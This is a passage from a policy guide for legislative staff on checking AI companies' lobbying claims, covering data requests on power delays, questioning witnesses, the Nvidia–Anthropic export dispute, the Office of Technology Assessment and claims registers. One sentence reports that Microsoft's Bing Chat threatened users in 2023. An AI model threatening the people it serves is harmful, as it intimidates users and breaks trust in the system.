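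Most lobbying claims that companies make in speeches, advertisements or meetings fall outside all of these rules. An official can ask the company to repeat the claim in a document where false statements carry a penalty, such as a permit application or a sworn answer to an agency. (The next section covers false testimony to Congress.) If the company words the claim more cautiously there, the official should use the cautious version.

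### A model data request

Suppose a developer asks for faster power-plant permits because a lack of electricity is delaying its American data centres. A testable version would be that, from October 2025 to September 2026, waiting for power delayed more of its American computing capacity than waiting for chips, buildings or money did. The request should ask for these records:

1. A list of every American data centre that the developer owns, rents or has contracted to use, with its location, owner, electric utility and capacity in megawatts.
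2. For each site, the planned and actual dates on which the building was ready for equipment, the chips arrived and the utility could supply full power.
3. Every request for a grid connection since January 2024, including those that a landlord or cloud supplier made for the developer, with the size, date, deposit and current status. The developer should mark requests that are alternatives for the same project.
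4. Utility bills for each operating site, showing monthly energy use and peak demand.
5. The number and model of chips installed and running each month, and of chips in storage, with the reason they were there.
6. Every notice from a utility, builder or chip supplier that a site would be late, with the cause it gave.
7. The capacity forecast that the board last saw before the company made the claim, and the one from a year earlier.
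8. Every document that the company used to prepare the claim.

The request should define its terms, because "ready" could mean that the roof is on or that the cooling works. It should list the records the agency will keep confidential and let the company propose narrower wording. The developer does not need to send customers' names, chip prices or floor plans. Since developers rent much of their computing, the official should send matching questions to their cloud suppliers and utilities. The FTC's chatbot order told companies not to seek records from separately incorporated affiliates, and a similar instruction here could exclude most of the evidence.

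The Energy Information Administration, the federal energy statistics agency, is the natural choice to survey companies about electricity use because it can require them to answer. It should allow time for public comment first. In early 2024 it ordered cryptocurrency miners to report their electricity use under an emergency procedure that skipped this step. The miners sued, and within about a month the agency dropped the survey and agreed to destroy the answers it had received.

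The official can then add up the delays in megawatt-months. If a 200 MW building stood finished for six months before the utility connected it, the developer lost 1,200 megawatt-months to a lack of power. If a 300 MW site had power for two months before its chips arrived, it lost 600 to a lack of chips. Power would then account for two-thirds of the delay, and the claim would pass. If the chips for the 300 MW site had been six months late instead of two, they would have caused 1,800 megawatt-months of delay, and the claim would fail even though the developer had waited half a year for electricity.

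## Questioning witnesses and using rival experts

A company can still choose its words carefully when it answers a data request. A hearing lets legislators publicly question the person who made the claim and then hear from someone who would gain if it were false. Legislators get little time at hearings, so most of the work comes beforehand.

### Before and after the hearing

Each member of a US House committee normally has five minutes to question a witness. The Congressional Research Service's *House Rule XI and Committee Rules That Govern Committee Markups and Hearings* (2025) explains that a committee can also allow up to an hour of extended questioning, divided equally between the parties, and can let staff ask the questions. An aide who has spent weeks studying a company's figures may ask better questions than a member who has only just seen them.

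Under the House's Truth in Testimony rule, witnesses from outside government must disclose:

- federal grants and contracts from the past 36 months that relate to the subject of the hearing, whether the money went to the witness or to an organisation the witness represents
- payments and contracts from foreign governments, on the same terms
- any post as a director, officer or adviser of an organisation with an interest in the subject

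This list does not include company money, so an economist whose think tank takes donations from an AI developer need not mention them. Disclosure is incomplete even for the money the rule covers. POGO's *Foreign Influence at the Witness Table?* found that no witness from the Atlantic Council, a think tank, had disclosed a federal grant or contract, although its annual report listed six US government offices as major donors. The witnesses may have thought the money was unrelated to their subject. In 2021 Representative Jim Banks proposed that House witnesses list their employers' foreign government donors even when they testify as individuals, according to Axios' *First look* (2021).

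An aide can close most of the gap without a new rule by asking every witness, including advocates of regulation, which parties with a stake in the bill have paid them or their employer in the past 36 months. The invitation letter is a good place to ask, since Senate committees' letters to witnesses can include requests for information, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Senate Committee Hearings* (2026). The aide can use the same letter to request a list of every number in the written statement, with its source, its date and the person who produced it. Members can then use their five minutes to ask about the unsourced numbers.

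After the hearing, members can send questions for the record, which are written questions whose answers enter the official record. Staff often set the deadline for submitting them within a few days (Research!America 2026), so the aide should draft them in advance. The printed record can also include letters from people who did not testify (Heitshusen 2026, *Senate Committee Hearings*), so a rival who wasn't invited can still correct a witness. A private company risks little by answering late or vaguely unless the committee is prepared to issue a subpoena. It helps if the chair gets the witness to agree to a date for answering before the hearing ends.

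### False statements and perjury

Two federal laws cover most lies to Congress. Section 1001 of the criminal code makes it a crime to knowingly and willfully make a materially false statement, even without an oath. A statement is material if it is capable of influencing the decision. In Congress, Section 1001 applies mainly to administrative paperwork and committee investigations and reviews, so it generally doesn't cover a lobbyist's pitch in a member's office. Section 1621, the general perjury law, requires an oath. Either offence can bring five years in prison, according to the Congressional Research Service's *False Statements and Perjury* (2024). A chair who wants both laws to apply should swear in the witnesses and announce the hearing as a review of specific claims.

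Prosecutions are rare, as Holland & Knight (2018), a law firm, observed. Michael Cohen, formerly Donald Trump's lawyer, pleaded guilty that year to lying to Congress about a proposed tower in Moscow. The baseball pitcher Roger Clemens went to trial over his testimony about steroids, and a jury acquitted him in 2012. There are several reasons why so few cases get that far:

- Prosecutors must prove that the witness knew the statement was false. The tobacco executives of 1994 testified only to what they believed, which made this very difficult.
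- Most lobbying claims are forecasts or opinions, which are seldom provably false when the witness makes them.
- Perjury before Congress has traditionally required two witnesses or their equivalent. Congress dropped that requirement in 1970 for testimony in court, but not for its own hearings.
- Congress can refer a case, but the Justice Department decides whether to bring it. Federal prosecutors have been selective, according to Lucas (2021), in *Before Fauci, Here Are 8 Others Accused of Lying to Congress*.

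A misleading answer under oath may not be a crime. At a bankruptcy hearing, a lawyer asked Samuel Bronston whether he had ever had a Swiss bank account. He truthfully replied that his company had once had one, but did not mention that he had too. In *Bronston v. United States* (1973), the Supreme Court threw out his perjury conviction because the answer was literally true. It held that the remedy for such answers was the "questioner's acuity", meaning sharper questioning.

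Suppose a member asks a developer's witness whether a lack of electricity has delayed any of the company's data centres, and the witness replies that power is the industry's biggest constraint. The witness hasn't said whether any data centre was delayed, so the member should ask again for a yes or no and, if yes, the name of the site. A precise answer is useful even if nobody will ever prosecute the witness for lying, because others can check it.

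### Altman in 2023 and 2025

On 16 May 2023 Sam Altman told a Senate Judiciary subcommittee that government intervention "will be critical to mitigate the risks of increasingly powerful" AI (O'Brien 2023, *Sam Altman pleads with Congress to regulate ‘increasingly powerful’ A.I. systems*). He proposed an agency that would license the most capable models and could "take that license away and ensure compliance with safety standards" (thezvi, *A Live Look at the Senate AI Hearing*).

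On 8 May 2025, Altman told the Senate Commerce Committee that requiring government approval before the release of powerful AI would be "disastrous". GigaLaw's *OpenAI's CEO Reverses Course, Calls AI Regulation 'Disastrous'* noted that licensing had been his "number one" recommendation two years earlier. That slightly overstates the contrast, because in 2023 a senator had asked Altman for a list of reforms and the licensing agency was the first item on it. Still, the shift was real, and Lima-Strong (2025) described several of the executives at the hearing as arguing more forcefully against regulation.

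The two statements don't strictly contradict each other. The 2023 proposal covered only models above a capability threshold, and Altman said then that new laws should not stop smaller companies and open-source projects from innovating. The 2025 question was about a European-style "heavy-handed prior approval" process, according to an unofficial transcript by Coconote. Its premise was wrong, because the EU AI Act does not require developers to get government approval before releasing a general-purpose model. Altman accepted the premise, and his answer has since circulated as evidence about licensing in general.

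Altman's interests and the political mood had also changed, as thezvi suggests, but a witness can change position for good reasons. A senator could have read Altman's 2023 proposal aloud and asked whether he still supported it, what evidence had changed his mind, and which OpenAI release a licence would have delayed. An answer to the last question would have made "disastrous" a testable claim. Fortune (2025) described the senators as largely friendly and deferential.

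### The "Oversight of AI" hearings

In *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, Leach (2026) studied how claims pass from witnesses to legislators. She analysed 15 hours of testimony from 21 witnesses at six Senate Judiciary subcommittee hearings in 2023 and 2024, starting with Altman's. She classified the witnesses by the interest they represented, then sorted passages of one to six lines into themes (thematic analysis).

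Leach found that industry witnesses made three arguments that senators then took up: AI will bring enormous benefits, its development is inevitable, and American companies must lead it to protect American values. Her most useful finding for an aide is that caveats disappear as claims pass from witnesses to senators. Altman told the first hearing that AI might one day help to cure cancer but that current systems couldn't do so. At the second, Senator Richard Blumenthal listed curing cancer among AI's "enormously productive uses". Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, estimated the cash value of human-level AI at $14 quadrillion or more, but Leach notes that he didn't explain the figure at the hearing. She also points out that witnesses' descriptions of AI were contradictory, since they called it unstoppable yet so fragile that regulation could halt its progress.

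The study is weaker evidence of industry influence than Leach claims. She writes that the witnesses "overwhelmingly represent the technology industry", and at one point counts ten of sixteen. Her table lists 21, of whom nine worked for technology companies at the time. It also labels Gary Marcus and Yoshua Bengio, academics who were arguing for stronger regulation, as partly from the industry. The order of events doesn't always fit her argument either. Leach quotes both an Nvidia executive and Senator Cory Booker saying that the AI genie was out of the bottle, but Booker said it four months earlier. She doesn't count how often senators accepted or challenged each argument. Blumenthal's belief in inevitability also did not stop him from proposing a licensing system with Senator Josh Hawley in September 2023.

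### When opposed witnesses reveal the truth

Members can't be expected to spot every missing caveat, but a witness with the opposite interest has a reason to look for them. In *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties* (1986), the economists Paul Milgrom and John Roberts worked out when such opposing interests are enough to bring out the truth. As Gentzkow and Kamenica summarise it in *Competition in Persuasion* (2011), at least one party must want the truth known, whatever it is. The parties must also have the evidence, be able to prove it, and be unable to lie.

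Suppose a committee asks whether a testing rule would delay releases. A developer that has yet to build a testing team will want to prove that it would, and a rival that already runs the tests will want to prove that it would not. Whichever answer is true, one of them will come forward to prove it, so the committee needs no expertise of its own.

The argument fails when all the companies share an interest. If there is no shortage of engineers, no developer gains by saying so, and ten developers will be no more informative than one. The committee then needs witnesses from outside the industry, such as a professional association of engineers on talent, or a grid's market monitor and consumer advocates on electricity. These witnesses have interests too, but they are useful because their interests differ from the developers'.

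*Advocates* (1999), by Mathias Dewatripont and Jean Tirole, explains why two partisans can be better than one neutral investigator. Suppose evidence may exist both for and against a rule, and a search on either side has a 50% chance of finding some. The official changes policy only if the evidence points one way, and can base investigators' pay only on that decision.

- One investigator, paid whenever policy changes, has a 50% chance of payment after searching one side. Searching both sides also gives 50%, because evidence on both sides cancels out. The second search is extra work for nothing.
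- Two advocates, each paid if the decision goes their way, each have a 25% chance of winning. A payment of a little over four times the cost of a search is enough to make both of them look.

Companies already pay advocates to look for evidence that supports them, so a committee often gets that work for free. It has to make sure that somebody has also paid to look for evidence on the other side. House rules help by letting the minority party demand at least one day of a hearing with witnesses of its choice.

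Adding an opposing witness can also leave officials knowing less. *Multi-Sender Disclosure with Costs* (Kartik, Lee and Suen, 2026) models parties that can hide evidence but not falsify it. If preparing evidence is expensive, a company that testifies alone may still present it, because officials will assume the worst about its silence. Once a rival testifies too, the company can expect the rival's evidence to correct some of that suspicion, so it has less reason to present its own. If the company instead faces penalties or exposure for hiding evidence, the effect reverses and each party reveals more. An aide who invites opposing witnesses should therefore make disclosure easier, for example by accepting ranges instead of exact figures, and make concealment riskier by asking for sworn answers.

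Gentzkow and Kamenica give another example of competition reducing information. Two drug companies can each publish trials of their own drug. If neither does, each sells to 25% of customers. If only one does, its share falls to 20% and the other's rises to 40%. If both do, each gets 34%. Both would gain if both published, but neither will, because each sells more by withholding its trials whatever the other does. The problem disappears if each company can test the other's drug, so a committee should ask each witness about the rival's figures as well as their own.

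### Nvidia and Anthropic on chip exports

On 30 April 2025 Anthropic urged the Commerce Department to tighten export limits on advanced AI chips. It wrote that smugglers had hidden chips in fake baby bumps and among live lobsters. Nvidia, which designs most of these chips, replied that American firms should innovate rather than "tell tall tales" about heavy, sensitive electronics. In May its chief executive, Jensen Huang, said there was "no evidence of any AI chip diversion". He also called the export controls a failure that had encouraged Chinese competitors, while Anthropic argued that they protected the American lead.

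Nvidia and Anthropic both had money at stake in the dispute over export controls. China accounted for about $17 billion, or 13%, of Nvidia's sales in its 2025 financial year. The controls hold back Anthropic's Chinese rivals and may leave more chips for American buyers. But in November 2025 Nvidia agreed to invest up to $10 billion in Anthropic, which committed to buying computing that runs on Nvidia's chips. Although the two companies still disagree about exports, neither has much reason to challenge the other's claims about electricity.

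On smuggling, one of them would always want the truth known, but neither could prove it. Nvidia sells largely through server makers and cannot see every resale, and Anthropic has no special view of the trade. The best evidence came from governments:

- Chinese customs had reported seizures involving a fake pregnancy and live lobsters, but the goods appear to have been ordinary computer parts. Anthropic's examples were real but said little about restricted chips.
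- In February 2025, three months before Huang's remark, Singapore charged three men with fraud over servers that may have contained restricted Nvidia chips. His "no evidence" was already doubtful.
- In December 2025 the US Justice Department announced that a Texas businessman and his company had pleaded guilty in a scheme to export at least $160 million of Nvidia's H100 and H200 chips. The scheme ran from October 2024 to May 2025.
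- In March 2026 prosecutors charged three people linked to the server maker Super Micro, including a co-founder, with diverting servers to China through a company in Southeast Asia that had bought about $2.5 billion of them. These were allegations, so an aide should check how the case has gone.

Anthropic was right that smuggling was happening. Nvidia was right that people don't carry data-centre servers under their clothes, but smugglers could use freight companies and false paperwork instead.

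The scale of the smuggling is less certain. The Center for a New American Security, a think tank, estimated in 2025 that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips were smuggled into China in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. At roughly $30,000 a chip, the Texas scheme involved about 5,300 chips, or 4% of the middle estimate. Enforcement cases cover only the smuggling that investigators caught, so they set a minimum but cannot confirm the estimate.

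No court case can settle whether the export controls work. Huang said that Nvidia's share of the Chinese market had fallen from 95% to 50%, but this measures Nvidia's lost market share, not the controls' effect on Chinese AI. Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce official in charge of the controls, told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei could make no more than 200,000 AI chips that year, which suggests that Chinese suppliers could not quickly fill the gap. DeepSeek's founder had said in 2024 that his problem was the ban on advanced chips, not money. These points favour Anthropic in the short run, but Huang's argument is about the long run, and he gave no date. China was trying to build its own chip industry before the controls began in 2022, so the industry's growth since then does not show that the controls caused it. CAISI's estimates of the capability gap can't separate the effect of chips from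 that of distillation or talent.

A committee could have made more progress by asking Huang what share of China's AI chips would be Chinese-made by 2028, with and without the controls, and then asking Anthropic the same question.

### Questions for a witness, and evasions to expect

The following order works for most claims, because each answer limits what the witness can say next.

1. What exactly is the figure, and which people, companies or models does it cover?
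2. Who produced it, who paid for it, and when can the committee have the source?
3. What would you expect to see if the claim were false, and have you looked?
4. What has your company done because it believes this?
5. Who disagrees with you, and what is their best evidence?
6. What result, by what date, would lead you to tell this committee that you were wrong?

The committee should then put questions 1 and 3 to the rival witness, and ask each of them which of the other's figures they accept. The opening question depends on the claim:

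| Claim | Opening question | Likely evasion | Follow-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Talent shortage | How many of your AI engineering posts have been open for over 90 days, and at what pay? | The story of one brilliant researcher without a visa | How many such cases did you have last year, and did you apply for O-1 visas? |
| Race with China | Which Chinese model is how far behind, on which tests? | "China won't slow down" | Which of your releases would this bill delay, and by how many days? |
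| Cost of a rule | Which section costs you the most, and how much of that work do you do already? | A national total from a trade association | What is your own company's figure for that section? |

Some evasive answers come up whatever the subject. A witness who says "we could need" is describing a possibility, so the member should ask what the company has contracted for or measured. If a witness says that everyone in the industry agrees, the member should ask for the name of someone who accepts the claim even though they would lose money if it were believed. "I'll get back to you" is often honest, since few executives know their vacancy figures by heart. The member should read the question into the record, agree a date for the answer, and send the question in writing the same day.

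## Deciding before the evidence is complete, and checking claims afterwards

A witness's written answers often arrive after the vote, so an official has to judge how much more checking a claim deserves. That depends on how much harm a mistake would do. More checking is worthwhile only if some result would change the decision.

### What a test is worth

As an illustration, suppose a developer asks a state to pay for a power line to a planned data centre and claims it will use the line's full capacity within three years. If the state builds the line, it gains $300 million if the claim is true and loses $200 million if it is false. Refusing costs nothing if the claim is false but gives up the $300 million gain if it is true. The official thinks the claim is 60% likely to be true.

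If the state builds the line without further checks, its expected gain is 0.6 × $300 million − 0.4 × $200 million = $100 million. Expected gains and losses are equal when the probability of a gain is 40%, so the state should build if the probability is higher.

Suppose the official can ask for customer contracts and chip orders first. A true claim would pass this test 90% of the time and a false one 20% of the time. A pass would raise the probability that the claim is true to 87%, and a failure would lower it to 16%, below the 40% needed to break even on building. Building only after a pass has an expected gain of 0.54 × 300 − 0.08 × 200 = $146 million, which is $46 million more than building without the test.

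Small changes can make the same test worthless:

- **Delay:** if the test takes a year and the wait cuts the gain from a useful line to $200 million, the expected gain falls to $92 million. The state does better by building now.
- **Confidence:** an official who starts out 90% sure would still be 53% sure after a failed test, and would build anyway.
- **Terms:** if the developer agrees to cover $150 million of any loss, the state should build whenever the probability is above 14%. Even a failed test leaves it at 16%.

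Negotiating better terms can therefore be a better use of an official's time than doing more research. The developer's response to the terms is also evidence, since a developer that doubts its own forecast will be reluctant to accept them.

### When a call for more evidence serves delay

Waiting for more evidence can do harm, and a company that opposes a rule can gain by asking policymakers to wait. In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) argue that the tobacco and fossil fuel industries used requests for more evidence to postpone regulation. They print three unlabelled quotations and ask readers to guess the subject of each. The quotations come from a cancer doctor's testimony to Congress on tobacco in 1965, a 1990 paper against climate action, and a 2024 letter by members of Congress opposing California's SB 1047. Their similarity proves little,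 because honest sceptics use the same words.

Their argument about who holds the evidence is stronger. In 2023 Microsoft's Bing Chat threatened some of its users, and Microsoft never published a report on the causes. Lawyers also advise companies not to put dangers in writing, because the documents could surface in a lawsuit. If no law requires developers to keep and share such records, the evidence that sceptics are waiting for may never exist.

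Casper and colleagues therefore separate two kinds of rule. Substantive regulation limits what developers may do with their systems, like a ban on a food ingredient. Process regulation governs how they work, like a requirement for nutrition labels. A lack of evidence can be a reason to postpone a substantive rule, but it is a reason to adopt a process rule, because process rules produce evidence. Casper and colleagues list 15 process measures, including registration of frontier models, outside risk assessments, incident reports and protection for whistleblowers.

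One of their targets was a 2024 article by Rishi Bommasani and 16 others, which held that "highly committal" policy should meet a high standard of evidence. Five of the 17 had company ties that the article did not disclose. Bommasani and a larger group in effect replied in *Science* in July 2025, this time listing several authors' company positions. They acknowledged that tobacco and fossil fuel companies had exploited uncertainty, and wrote that governments should not stay idle while evidence is limited. They recommended testing before release, more disclosure by developers, monitoring of harms after release and legal protection for outside researchers.

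The two camps now agree on most reporting duties. They still disagree about how much evidence should be required before restricting what developers may build, and about thresholds for training compute. Casper and colleagues defend thresholds for process rules because the worst outcome is some unnecessary paperwork. The *Science* article warns against relying on them absolutely. Anthropic's December 2026 disclosure supports the warning, since a threshold of 10^26 operations would miss most of that year's Claude models.

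Casper and colleagues also expect their measures to impose a light burden. This is a cost forecast, so it needs the same checks as one from industry. They point out that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have already promised to carry out the most demanding measures. That suggests the extra cost would be small for those three, but not necessarily for a newer company.

An official can test a call for more evidence by asking what result would be enough, by what date, and whether whoever makes it supports the rule that would produce that evidence. A developer that asks for proof of harm but opposes incident reporting is making that proof harder to get.

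### Rules that let government learn

A temporary rule expires unless the government renews it, so it suits a claim that is plausible but poorly supported. For example, Britain's Migration Advisory Committee recommended 18-month visa access.

The three-year override of state laws in the Great American AI Act could work in the same way, but Congress would learn little from it unless somebody collected the data. The law could require each large developer to report its spending on complying with state laws, its delayed releases and its safety incidents, starting a year before the override to provide a baseline. Congress could also specify in advance which results would justify renewal. The *Science* article recommends such if-then commitments because people who disagree about what the evidence will show can still agree on how to respond to it.

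Temporary rules have drawbacks. A company may wait for a rule to lapse instead of investing in cheaper ways to comply, which makes the rule look more expensive than a permanent one would be. An expiry date does little to help with irreversible decisions, such as building a power plant or letting a developer publish a model's weights. It also doesn't guarantee a review. President Trump renewed the $100,000 H-1B payment for a second year after the courts had stopped the government from collecting it. A law can prevent automatic renewal by requiring an agency to publish its findings first.

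### Who can do the checking

Few legislative offices can run these tests alone, but several public bodies can help.

| Who | Suitable claims | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Congressional Research Service | What a law says, what earlier studies found | Must cover every subject before Congress |
| Government Accountability Office (GAO) | Whether a programme works, whether records support a figure | Mostly examines existing programmes |
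| Congressional Budget Office | What a bill would cost or raise | Results depend on assumptions about behaviour |
| CAISI and the UK's AISI | What a model can do, how far behind a rival is | Part of governments with their own policies to defend |
| Outside academics | Questions that need months of work | Slow, and sometimes funded by the industry |

GAO's science and technology team has grown from 49 people in 2019 to more than 100, according to Transformer's *How to fill Congress’s AI knowledge gap*. Congressional offices also borrow technologists through fellowships, though critics say some of these are too close to the technology industry. An office that takes a fellow, or asks a professor for help, should ask who pays them. Casper and colleagues cite a study that found most of the academic computer scientists it examined had taken money from or worked for a large technology company.

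### The Office of Technology Assessment

Congress once had an agency for this work, the Office of Technology Assessment, which it created in 1972. The office had about 200 staff and produced about 750 assessments, background papers and other documents, including the 1993 inquiry into drug costs. Outside experts reviewed its assessments, which set out several policy options (Physics Today's *The dream of a more science-savvy Congress refuses to die*).

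The Federation of American Scientists' *Demand is the Hard Part* (2026) describes how the office earned its reputation. By 1977 its first director had resigned, and members of its board had placed their own aides on the staff. The board, six senators and six representatives split evenly by party, then stopped taking part in hiring and in choosing expert panels. In 1984 the office refused a Pentagon request to withdraw a paper on missile defence.

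Congress stopped funding the Office of Technology Assessment in 1995, during a wider Republican effort to shrink government. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Office of Technology Assessment*, critics said that its reports took too long for the pace of legislation, that some were biased, and above all that other bodies already did the same work or could take it over. That last claim can be checked against the later output of the Government Accountability Office, the main successor, which produced 16 technology assessments from 2002 to 2019, about one a year. The old office had averaged more than 30 publications a year. Many of its publications were shorter papers, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that nobody took over most of the work.

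The Federation of American Scientists, a science policy group that keeps the office's archive, gives a different explanation, that too few members of Congress used the office. The group wants a new office, so this admission is more credible than praise would be, but the group gives no usage figures. The office's design may have contributed to the low use, because committee leaders made the requests and other members received only summaries.

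Congress never repealed the law that set up the office, so it could revive the office by funding it. The House voted for $6 million in 2019, but the final budget left it out. In May 2025, 34 House Democrats asked for the same sum (Capitol Hill Citizen (2025)). The office cost $22 million a year when it closed, about $45 million in today's money. Transformer reports one expert's estimate that an equivalent would now need closer to $100 million.

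In late October 2026, a bipartisan group introduced a bill for a Congressional Office of Technology. *Another bipartisan push to reboot Congress' tech expertise office is underway* (Will, 2026) reports that the office would have to answer questions within two weeks, which addresses the old complaint about speed. At the pace of the researchers who checked the tobacco companies' quotations, one person could check about 40 pages in that time. The bill specifies no funding and will lapse if Congress does not pass it by early January.

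The bill would also let the office use scientists and engineers on leave from industry for up to a year. They would know the technology well, but someone who expects to return to a developer should not check that developer's claims.

Two narrower drafts appeared in July 2026. The *Tech FUTURES Act of 2026* (2026) would make GAO's technology team permanent in law, and the *Tech CONNECT Act of 2026* (2026) would create an adviser's office to direct members' questions to the right experts. Either would probably be easier to pass than a bill creating a new agency, and the second directly addresses low demand.

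### A claims register

A claims register is a dated public list of claims made to a government body, each with the result that would confirm or refute it. A committee's staff could keep one in a spreadsheet. This is how Brad Smith's warning about engineers leaving the country might look, with illustrative thresholds:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Speaker and date | Brad Smith, president of Microsoft, October 2026 |
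| Claim | Signals such as the suspension would send "the most talented next wave" of AI software engineers "to other countries" |
| Policy request | That the White House "look again" at suspending the first green-card step for eight employers |
| Testable statement | In the 12 months after the suspension, the eight employers' AI engineering staff abroad will grow faster than at similar employers that kept access |
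| Confirmed if | Growth is at least 10 percentage points higher |
| Refuted if | Growth is no higher |
| Evidence | Monthly staff numbers by country, from October 2025, in sworn answers |
| Void if | The government lifts the suspension within six months |
| Speaker's reply | Microsoft may correct the wording before publication |
| Scoring date | 31 January 2028 |
| Status | Open |

The "void" line matters because the warning might persuade the White House to reverse the suspension. Nobody would then learn whether the engineers would have left, so Smith should get neither credit nor blame. As written, the entry would miss engineers who leave to join a foreign company.

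AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) shows that the format works in public. Each entry gives the claim, a measure, a grading rule, links to evidence and a history of changes. In August 2026 the site listed 12 forecasts, of which five had come due and one had come true. One of the misses was Geoffrey Hinton's 2016 advice to stop training radiologists because AI would outperform them within five years. The number of American radiologists rose by 17% from 2014 to 2023.

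The site collects the "loudest" predictions, which are more likely than ordinary ones to fail. A government register needs a rule for what goes in, such as recording every factual claim that a company, advocate or agency makes when requesting legislation. Otherwise the person who keeps it can make anyone look unreliable by choosing which claims to record.

The scoring rule also needs to be set beforehand, because it can change the result. The State of AI Report, an annual review, has graded 69 of its own predictions as 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses. Its score is 48% if only full hits count and 57% if partial hits earn half a point.

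### Using a speaker's record

A short track record should change an official's view of a speaker only a little. One simple method is to add one imaginary correct claim and one imaginary incorrect claim to each speaker's total. A speaker who was right on their only claim then scores 67%, and one who was right on eight claims out of ten scores 75%.

If about half of all such claims turn out to be true, a speaker's record of being right 75% of the time corresponds to a likelihood ratio of roughly 3. An official who would otherwise give a new claim a 30% chance of being true should raise that to about 56% when this speaker makes it.

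Officials should keep separate records for each family of claims, because a company that forecasts its computing needs well may still exaggerate the cost of a rule. Recording the direction and size of errors is also useful. If a trade association's cost estimates are usually twice the real figure, an official can halve the next one instead of ignoring it.

Scoring gives speakers a reason to be vague, so the register should count claims that were too vague to test and publish that number beside the score. A company that corrects its own mistake before the scoring date should get some credit, so that companies have a reason to correct mistakes early.

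### Who was right about AI progress

On 24 October 2026 the writer Benjamin Todd scored 18 months of predictions about AI in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026). He found that superforecasters, people with the best records at predicting world events, had underestimated progress the most, along with the general public. AI experts did better but still expected slower progress than occurred. Company leaders were mostly too optimistic, but only slightly. Someone who had read their "six months" as six to 18 months would have done well.

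Some of the misses were large:

- Todd himself expected AI to score 32% on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics, by the end of 2026, and he was more bullish than most. AI scored 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026.
- Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion in annualised revenue by the end of 2026. They had reached $100 billion by July.
- In a survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers in December 2024, the median answer was that AI would not solve a famous open problem in mathematics, such as a Millennium Prize problem, until about 2054. Todd writes that AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, though formal validation could take several years, and that it had solved hundreds of other open problems by October.

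Todd agrees with the pessimists, who were right that AI has not yet had large effects on output or employment in the wider economy. He also had an interest in the result, because he had argued in early 2025 that human-level AI by 2030 was a serious possibility. However, he graded several of his own forecasts as much too slow.

"Almost everyone" is too strong. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found that the median forecast in one survey was 40% on FrontierMath, where the result was 40.7%, but 20 points too low on a test of cyber skills. The AI Forecast Ledger appears to contradict Todd on company leaders, since it marks dated predictions by Sam Altman, Dario Amodei and Elon Musk as missed. They differ mostly because the Ledger counts a forecast that comes true late as a miss, while Todd gives it most of the credit. For example, Amodei's prediction that AI would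 write 90% of code by 2025 missed its date, but AI now writes most of the code at the leading developers.

Both ways of scoring are useful to government. If a law has to be ready before a capability arrives, a forecast that is a year early does little harm, while one that is 28 years late does a great deal. An official who dismissed the companies' forecasts as hype and relied on the superforecasters would have prepared for much weaker systems than the ones that arrived. The companies had a commercial interest, but they had also seen unreleased models, and on this subject that knowledge outweighed the bias.

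That record covers forecasts of what AI can do. It is no reason to trust the same companies' estimates of what a bill would cost, and industry estimates of such costs have usually been too high.
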